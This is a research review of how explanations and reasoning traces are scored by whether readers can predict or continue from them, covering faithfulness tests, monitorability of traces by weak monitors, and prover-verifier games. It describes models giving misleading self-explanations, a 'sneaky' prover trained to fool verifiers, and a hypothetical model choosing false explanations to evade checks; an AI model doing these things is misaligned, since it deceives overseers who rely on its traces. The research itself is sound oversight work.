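One student model trains on the teacher's inputs and outputs, and another trains on the same examples with explanations added. The explanations are scored by how much they improve the student's accuracy at predicting the teacher's outputs. This score applies to the method of explaining as a whole, not to individual explanations.

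The teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation method highlighted the 10% of words it rated most important to the decision. As a control, Pruthi and colleagues included a trivial code that highlighted the first 10% of words in a positive review and the next 10% in a negative one. A student that saw these highlights at test time could score perfectly. In one experiment with 1,000 training reviews, the student scored 91.5% without explanations, 93.9% with the words that the teacher's attention weighted most heavily, and 82.8% with the trivial code.

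The control results were less clear for an older type of student network that also learned to predict the highlights. With 4,000 reviews, its accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with randomly chosen words, 77.4% with the trivial code and 77.1% with LIME, one of the genuine methods. Much of the improvement probably came from having a second task to learn, so random explanations are a better baseline here than no explanations.

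The method also has a loophole. An explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would let the student copy the teacher exactly, though no person could understand the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues closed the loophole by allowing only formats that people can understand and by using students with different architectures.

A study with 30 crowdworkers found no evidence that the ranking of methods carries over to people. The workers studied 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the teacher model's output on 20 without highlights. Their average accuracy was 69% after attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

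### Predicting answers to changed questions

Counterfactual simulation deals with leakage differently. The reader already knows the model's original answer, so repeating that answer doesn't improve an explanation's score. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to free-form explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

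In one of the paper's real examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 said it was not. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, yet it would lead a reader to predict GPT-4's answer incorrectly.

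Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation, together with common sense, implied an answer to each one. Questions with no implied answer dropped out, leaving a set C*. With h(x′) for the answer the reader infers and o(x′) for the model's actual answer, the main score is

precision = (1 / |C*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over the questions x′ in C*

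If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 0.83. A second score, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in C*, so it is higher for explanations that apply to a wide range of cases.

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explanations had a precision between 77% and 84%. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. It was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to produce explanations people like may not make them more predictive.

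These precision scores have no baseline. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, and a reader who knows the original answer may do better than that without an explanation. Chen and colleagues did show that the content of the explanation matters, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when they made a model justify the answer it had rejected. But those explanations misled readers, so the drop does not show how much the normal ones helped.

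### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers also score explanations of parts of a model this way. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a neuron in a language model has an activation, a number that shows how strongly it responds. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and write a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then acted as the reader, using only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The description's simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

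Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "launch moved from March to June" are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. A reader given the description "names of months" might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the actual activations. A reader given "the word March" might predict 10 for March and 0 elsewhere, for a correlation of 0.76. But the description "capitalized words" would also score 0.99 on this passage. Showing that it is wrong requires passages with capitalized words that do not activate the neuron.

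OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

Many researchers have since moved from neurons to features, which they extract with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Features tend to have a single meaning more often than neurons do, but there can be millions of them, and each is inactive on nearly all text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a good description should above all separate the passages that activate a feature from those that do not. Simulation scoring usually concentrates on passages with strong activations. They proposed five alternatives, and compared four of them and simulation with people's ratings of how well descriptions fitted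 passages:

| Score | The reader's task | What it rewards | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token | The right tokens and relative strengths | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide which whole passages activate the feature | The right kind of passage, even if the description is wrong about the token | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature | The right tokens, even if the description misses the context | 0.69 |
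| Surprisal | Predict the text of a passage, given the description | Making activating passages easier to predict | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Measure the similarity between description and passage | Closeness in meaning | 0.32 |
| Intervention | Judge how well the description fits text the model writes while researchers alter the feature | The feature's effect on output | not reported |

Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and they work best together. A description that scores well on fuzzing but badly on detection probably names common tokens without identifying the contexts where they matter.

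The choice of test passages changes which descriptions look good. Descriptions that a model wrote from only the strongest activations were specific but missed many weaker activations. A test on the strongest activations alone would not have revealed those misses.

Only intervention scoring tests what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. On average, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look inexplicable may need a different kind of description.

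### Tests of self-explanations in 2026

In the largest recent test of this kind, models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict how they would answer similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, from Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2. The models answered yes-or-no questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. In most datasets, the similar case was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

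Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy in predicting the model from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 percentage points and the normalized gain is 30%, meaning the explanations removed a net 30% of the reader's errors. All 18 models had gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The average normalized gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes diagnosis.

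An explanation might help only because it contains sensible reasoning about the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models). The drop was statistically significant in all five model families, which supports the claim that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, but another model's explanation still provided around 90% of the benefit.

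Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. They tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage, and used GPT-5-mini as the reader. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering raised the reader's accuracy in predicting the model by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the reader correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the office was founded. This fact about the passage would help a reader predict any competent model.

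Hong and Roth also tested explanations based on a separate measurement of which parts of the passage had influenced the answer. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template gave gains of 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as fluent prose, the gain fell to about 2 points.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studies a harder case, in which models explain their unusual behaviour or mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of the five readers, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations improved weak readers' predictions but worsened strong readers', because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the models' behaviour that were often wrong. The favourable results of Mayne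 and colleagues may therefore depend on tasks with a short list of features that an explanation can name.

The reader's strength matters in other studies too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations raised a weaker reader model's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger one's by about 0.15, since the stronger model did better without them. These models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Twenty-eight people, who had to guess every time, improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

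Evidence from other tasks is also mixed on whether models have special access to themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own internal features did so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. Explainers also did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining, so similarity may account for some of the advantage. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

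### From prediction to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Even if that is right, an explanation that helps with prediction may not be faithful.

For example, suppose a model diagnoses heart disease by age, but its explanation cites cholesterol, which tends to rise with age. Age and cholesterol give the same diagnosis for 90 of 100 randomly chosen patients, so a reader who believes the explanation will predict the model correctly 90 times. If the same reader would have been correct 70 times without the explanation, the normalized gain is 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%. This false explanation would score far above the highest overall result for any of the 18 models.

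Defenders of these tests can reply that new cases still rule out many false explanations. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases has only a 12% chance of getting 20 random cases all right. Well-chosen cases can rule out a false explanation faster. If two patients differ only in age and the model changes its answer, that pair is enough to rule out the cholesterol explanation. Not all of Mayne and colleagues' cases isolate one feature, because they allowed up to two to differ to test how features combine while keeping the explanation relevant.

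Their test caught false explanations of this kind. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Across the models whose rates Mayne and colleagues list, 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five readers made the wrong prediction.

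The reply is strongest when an explanation lets a reader predict the model almost perfectly on cases chosen to distinguish between rival explanations. Actual explanations fall far short of that standard. A normalized gain of 37% leaves most of the reader's errors in place, and with an average that low, many of the explanations could be partly or wholly false.

Some false explanations could still let a reader predict every answer in a test correctly. A model might add up risk factors or compare the patient with similar cases from its training data, and both methods could give the same answer for every patient tested. They would give different answers only for unusual patients. OpenAI acknowledges the same limitation for neuron descriptions, which may capture only a correlation and fail on unfamiliar text.

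An explanation can also be predictive because the test never varies the factors that the explanation omits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that reasoning can contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's prediction, yet omit a hint in the prompt that influenced it. The paper argues that such an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Either way, a reader would discover the omission only from cases where the hint is changed or removed.

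A low gain doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful, either. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but no person can use them. A reader may also need knowledge that the explanation was never meant to provide. In one of their examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing how much each weighs. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

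Randomness in the model's answers also lowers the gain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to judging faithfulness from single runs, because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a normalized gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

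All these experiments use models with no obvious reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide its reasoning. Such a model could choose a false explanation that predicts its behaviour well in the cases a reader is likely to check.

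## Reasoning traces scored by weaker models

A model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so another model can continue from part of the trace and try to solve the problem. If the second model succeeds more often than it does without the trace, the trace contains information it can use.

Researchers often pick a reader weaker than the writer, because a strong reader can fill in steps that the writer skipped. Suppose a trace states that n² + n is even and gives no reason. A strong reader can work out that n² + n is n(n + 1) and that one of two consecutive numbers must be even, so it does as well with this trace as with a complete one. A weak reader may get stuck, which reveals the gap. Weak readers also matter in practice, because developers use small, cheap models to monitor large ones and train small models on large models' traces. But a weak reader can also fail because it lacks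 knowledge or skill that no trace could reasonably supply.

### Transfer utility

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) turned this idea into a measure called transfer utility. They take a trace that led to the correct answer and give a weak model the problem and the trace's first three sentences, formatted as the start of the weak model's own response. The weak model continues for up to 1,024 tokens and answers. It then starts again from the first six sentences, the first nine, and so on up to the full trace. To compare traces of different lengths, the researchers group these prefixes by the percentage of the trace each covers, in steps of 2%.

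Let X be the set of percentages, and μ(x) the readers' average accuracy after seeing the first x% of a writer's traces. First-order transfer utility is the mean accuracy over all prefixes:

FOTU = (1 / |X|) · Σ μ(x), summed over x in X

Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the first successes are spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces for which a reader first answers correctly at x%, leaving out traces from which it never does. Then

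SOTU = −Σ h(x) · log h(x) / log |X|, summed over x in X

The score is the entropy of the first successes across the prefixes, scaled so that it is 1 if they are spread evenly and 0 if they all come at the same point. With several readers, it is the average of their individual scores.

Suppose a reader tries ten traces from each of four writers, with five prefixes per trace, and stays right once it has found the answer. The middle columns show how many of the ten problems it solves from each prefix.

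| How the writer's traces proceed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | FOTU | SOTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the first sentence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Steady progress | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Most of the help near the end | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| No help until the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0 |

One score is not enough because a trace that opens with the answer gets a perfect first-order score without any reasoning, as the first row shows.

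FOTU measures how well the reader model scores downstream, not how much it improves over its score alone. But the two main readers, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), solved only 20% to 27% of the problems on their own.

### Which writers help weak readers

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models. Each model attempted 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). They left out closed models such as GPT-5, whose providers release only summaries of the traces.

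In their abstract, they report that traces from the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. Their detailed results are more mixed, as these seven writers show:

| Writer | Accuracy | FOTU rank | Length rank (1 = shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
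| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The abstract's summary fits GPT-OSS-120B, which is the most accurate writer but ranks 11th of 12 for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third for transfer utility. Magistral-Small ranks last for transfer utility but is only seventh in accuracy.

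The main statistical evidence that better reasoners write less helpful traces is a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and FOTU, pooled across all 36 combinations of writer and dataset. The writers were most accurate on MATH, averaging 83%, and had their lowest FOTU there, averaging 0.45. On GPQA they averaged 50% accuracy and a FOTU of 0.55. This difference between datasets makes the pooled correlation more negative, regardless of which writers are better. Within each dataset, the scores that Roytburg and colleagues list give correlations of only about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With 12 writers, none of these is distinguishable from zero, so the evidence is weak.

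Length predicts transfer utility much better, with a FOTU correlation of 0.83 on MATH and GPQA and 0.69 on LSAT. To see whether FOTU measures anything besides length, Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicted and ranked the writers again. The new ranking agreed well with the original on LSAT (0.80) but modestly on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44), where the agreement was not statistically significant.

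SOTU correlates even more strongly with length (−0.91). This may be partly an artefact of the method, because a long trace has more prefixes and so gives the reader more early chances to succeed.

The choice of reader matters less. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had an average correlation of 0.90, and those from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.3-70B, a much stronger reader, had a correlation of 0.92 on a subset of MATH. But strong readers can narrow the differences between writers' scores. On 151 MATH problems, FOTU ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 with Phi-3-Mini as the reader and from 0.83 to 0.98 with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Writers also gained more from a reader in their own model family. Replacing Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B raised the scores of Qwen-based writers by 0.33 on these problems and those of other writers by 0.24.

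### Copying the answer or continuing the reasoning

A reader may succeed with a prefix only because the prefix states the answer. Roytburg and colleagues searched for the first statement of the correct answer in each trace and recalculated FOTU without the prefixes that included it. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT.

Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so much of its lead came from prefixes that revealed the answer. OpenReasoning-32B ranked first on all three datasets. GPT-OSS-120B dropped to last on MATH and GPQA, so answer leakage does not explain its low rank.

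Writers whose correct traces helped readers most also tended to have the most helpful wrong traces (those that ended in a wrong answer), with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. This suggests that readers were not only copying answers, because then writers with high transfer utility should have misled them most when wrong. Readers' accuracy was still about 33 percentage points lower with wrong traces than with correct ones.

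Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, more directly separated copying from continuing the reasoning. They cut traces from three writers into ten segments and gave progressively longer prefixes to four weaker reasoning models. These readers either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first. With the complete trace, they came very close to the writer's accuracy in both conditions.

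On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, letting readers continue from shorter prefixes made a large difference. When readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came once the prefix had stated the answer. When they could continue, 88.1% came before that point. Some of those early successes must be problems the readers could solve without help, since their unaided accuracy on AIME ranged from 16% to 46%. Even so, the contrast suggests that an immediate-answer test on AIME mostly measures whether the prefix states the answer, while transfer utility, which lets the reader continue, measures more than that.

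The pattern differed on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that rely heavily on knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the trace, even when readers had to answer immediately. This is probably because they often knew or guessed the answer. The solution to a ZebraLogic puzzle is a whole grid of facts, such as who lives in which house. When readers first succeeded on these puzzles, the trace contained 83% of the grid on average if they had to answer immediately, and 38% if they could continue.

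### Monitorability

Another model can also use a trace to check on the model that wrote it. The checking model, called a monitor, predicts some property of the writer's behaviour, such as whether it made a mistake or cheated on a task. Monitorability is how useful the trace is for making that prediction. As with other texts, the most informative measure is the gain, which is how much the trace improves the monitor's predictions.

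Roytburg and colleagues tested whether writers with high transfer utility are also easier to monitor for mistakes. They showed three weak monitors complete traces from 11 of the 12 writers and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors, which are realistic but come from unusually hard problems that most writers had failed. The others were correct until Gemini 2.5 Pro edited them to include one error and a wrong final answer. These edited traces allow fairer comparisons between writers but may show signs of the editing.

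The table gives the correlation between a writer's FOTU and the monitor's F-score for finding its wrong traces.

| Monitor | Errors | MATH | LSAT | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Inserted | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Natural | 0.81 | 0.59 | −0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Inserted | 0.84 | −0.30 | −0.63 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Natural | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Inserted | −0.61 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
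| Llama-3.2-1B | Natural | 0.38 | −0.04 | −0.46 |

The best case is Phi-3-Mini on MATH. It could solve only 21% of the problems itself, but its balanced accuracy was 87% on inserted errors and 79% on natural ones, so the traces probably did help it. Its F-score on natural errors was 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. Adjusting for length lowered the correlations with FOTU to 0.75 for inserted errors and 0.58 for natural ones, and the second was no longer quite significant.

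The other results are much less encouraging. Llama-3.2-1B's negative correlation on MATH means little, because its balanced accuracy on inserted errors was only 40%, worse than guessing. On GPQA, all three monitors were close to chance. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the second-highest FOTU on that dataset, but Phi-3-Mini caught none of its natural errors, so a trace can be easy for a weak model to continue and still be almost impossible for it to check. A small model can check arithmetic from the page, but to check a scientific claim it also has to know the relevant facts.

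Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to traces that help weak readers. A reward model scores another model's outputs, and developers use the scores to train that model. The researchers tested two reward models that score whole responses and one that scores each step, using problems that all 12 writers had solved. The reward scores' correlations with FOTU ranged from −0.09 to −0.05, so training on these scores would provide little incentive for traces that help weak readers.

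### Correct answers with invalid traces

A trace may lead to the right answer without being a valid argument for it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge the validity and faithfulness of traces, because a model can get an answer right by recalling it or matching a familiar pattern.

People already draw serious conclusions from reasoning traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 investigation involving METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The investigators read the traces of a large group of interacting agents and reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments. Such conclusions assume that a trace is a reliable guide to how a model reached its output.

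Checking the validity of ordinary prose is hard, so Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, a program can identify which quantities every step should use. In one example, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). The number of organs per manatee is the sum of its glands and ilea. A step that instead adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea is invalid, but it gives the same result because the number of manatees is also 21.

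Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model only on valid traces, for problems needing up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in its training.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

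Just over half of the 750 invalid traces at the hardest level had no errors in syntax or arithmetic, so a monitor could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. In nearly all of these traces, the mistake was a step that used the wrong quantities. Some of the 750 correct answers were probably luck, since always answering zero would be right on about 15% of problems.

A second experiment showed that a trace can help the model that writes it even when the trace is unreadable. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces whose opening sentences had their words and numbers shuffled. With about 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, though none of its traces passed the validity check. A model trained to answer without a trace solved 25%.

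These models have only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to the most advanced systems. Still, the experiments show that traces can become less reliable on harder problems even when a model has seen only valid examples and has no incentive to hide anything.

### Prover-verifier games

Developers can measure whether a weaker model can check a trace, and they can also train the writer to make checking easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family this way at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), building on a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues.

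OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model's solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones.

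In the game, the prover writes a solution and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether it is correct. The prover's instructions assign it either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and then the prover trains against the new verifier. The verifier's examples come from all earlier rounds, so they include the tricks that fooled it before. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one, however cleverly written (soundness).

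Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

R = V′, if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky)

R = −V′, if V′ > 0 and the solution does not suit the role

R = −1, if V′ ≤ 0

A helpful prover gets 0.8 for a correct solution with V′ = 0.8, and −0.8 for an incorrect solution with the same score. A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average gets −1, which is lower than the incorrect solution's reward. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool under that reward.

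Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible to these time-limited checkers as those of the starting model, which had trained on human-written mathematics, and they were correct much more often. However, OpenAI reports that accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

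The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge as training went on, which suggests that similar flaws escape small models and hurried people. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed. In another pilot with similar flaws, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly, so training against a weak model does not automatically help people.

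The verifier also has to be weaker than the prover by the right amount. The main results used a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

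Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover into a solver and a translator. The solver trains only to get answers right, and the translator then rewrites its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, but it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing. On a set of grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

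The result is promising, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. They also did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They call the translator faithful, but they mean only that its answer matches the solver's. The proof it writes may differ greatly from the reasoning the solver used to find that answer.

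*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) drops the sneaky role and the verifier. It cuts off the writer's trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and rewards the writer if a smaller model can finish the problem correctly from there. The smaller model's success counts ten times as much as the correctness of the writer's own answer. The writer's average accuracy was 77.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems and 14.8% on AIME, compared with 76.2% and 11.6% after training on correct answers alone. Roytburg and colleagues point out that these results do not show whether the traces became more legible.

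## Where human readers and model readers disagree

Few researchers have given people and a model the same text and the same task, which is the direct way to test whether a text that helps a model also helps people. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured how well people did with a text and compared the results with an automatic score, or that asked people to rate texts that had helped a model.

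### People doing tasks with summaries

In *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023), 20 graduate students answered four questions about a news article, chose which of 11 topic tags fitted it, or rated how similar two articles were on a scale from 1 to 4. They worked from either the full text or a summary, and nobody saw two versions of the same article. The 4,000 texts were 400 articles, 400 human-written summaries and 3,200 summaries from eight programs. The simplest program copied an article's opening sentences, and the most advanced was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI.

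Pu and colleagues wrote one set of questions from the articles and another from the human summaries. The table gives the students' average score and the time they took. For similarity, the score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Task | Full text | Human summary | Machine summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the article (token F1) | 0.68, 212 s | 0.37, 83 s | 0.32, 89 s |
| Questions from the human summary (token F1) | 0.51, 280 s | 0.75, 94 s | 0.27, 108 s |
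| Choosing tags (F1) | 0.895, 73 s | 0.916, 34 s | 0.895, 29 s |
| Rating similarity (error) | 0.91, 38 s | 0.77, 20 s | 1.05, 22 s |

Summaries saved a lot of time on every task. They roughly halved scores on questions about the article but did not make students' choice of tags worse. Human summaries led to better similarity ratings than the full articles did. Machine summaries led to slightly worse ratings on average, though those from the three best programs led to better ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that overall judgements need less information than specific questions do, and that extra detail can even get in the way. The human summaries' high score on their own questions is partly an artefact, because a student who found a different correct answer in the article lost points.

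Pu and colleagues then checked whether 14 automatic metrics could predict which programs' summaries helped the students most. Of these, only SummaQA has a model answer questions from the summary. The table compares its correlations with those of ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and Embedding Average, which compares the average meaning of the words in two texts.

| Metric | Questions from the article | Choosing tags | Rating similarity |
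|---|---|---|---|
| SummaQA | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Embedding Average | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The model reader agreed well with people on questions about details, but so did a simple count of shared words. On the other two tasks, SummaQA's correlations were too low to distinguish from zero with only eight programs. As with QAEval, correlations for individual summaries were much lower than for whole programs.

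No single score could have predicted success on every task, because the students' results differed so much between tasks. Across programs, the correlations between students' scores on questions and on tags were between −0.2 and 0.2. GPT-3's summaries ranked second for choosing tags and second to last for answering questions, because they gave the gist of a story and left out names and dates. Noise may also explain some of the low correlations, since the programs' average scores for choosing tags all fell between 0.88 and 0.91 and each came from only 100 responses. Pu and colleagues did not measure how well students would have done with no text.

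### Explanations that help people answer questions

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that models had written for their own answers. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. Participants had to answer each question correctly, not predict the model's answer. Five people answered each question, read the explanation and answered again, and the researchers took the majority answer each time.

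| Result | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after ("useful") | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Wrong after ("not useful") | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right both times ("unsure") | 47.2% | 29.9% |

These categories aren't enough to calculate the gain, because "not useful" combines people who were wrong all along with people whom the explanation misled. On StrategyQA, 65% of the majority answers were right after the explanation. Between 47% and 82% could have been right before it, so accuracy could have risen by as much as 18 percentage points or fallen by as much as 17.

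A false explanation can help people too. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The explanation dated the movement to the late 1600s and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. People who had answered wrongly switched to the correct answer, "yes", so the explanation counted as useful.

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how useful its explanations were. T5-large answered more StrategyQA questions correctly than GPT-3 (67% versus 60%), but a smaller share of its explanations were useful (15% versus 20%). For individual questions, the association between whether the model answered correctly and its explanation's usefulness category was only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

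Joshi and colleagues got a better result from a model reader. To compute their score, GEN-U, they give a small model several questions related to the original one, such as a rephrased version or one with the opposite answer. A related question counts as 1 if the explanation turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if the model was right both times and −1 if the model is wrong after reading the explanation. GEN-U is the most common of these values. Its association with usefulness to people was 0.227, much higher than 0.035 but still low, as they acknowledge. When they trained T5-large to raise this score, the share of explanations useful to people rose only from 15.1% to 17.0%.

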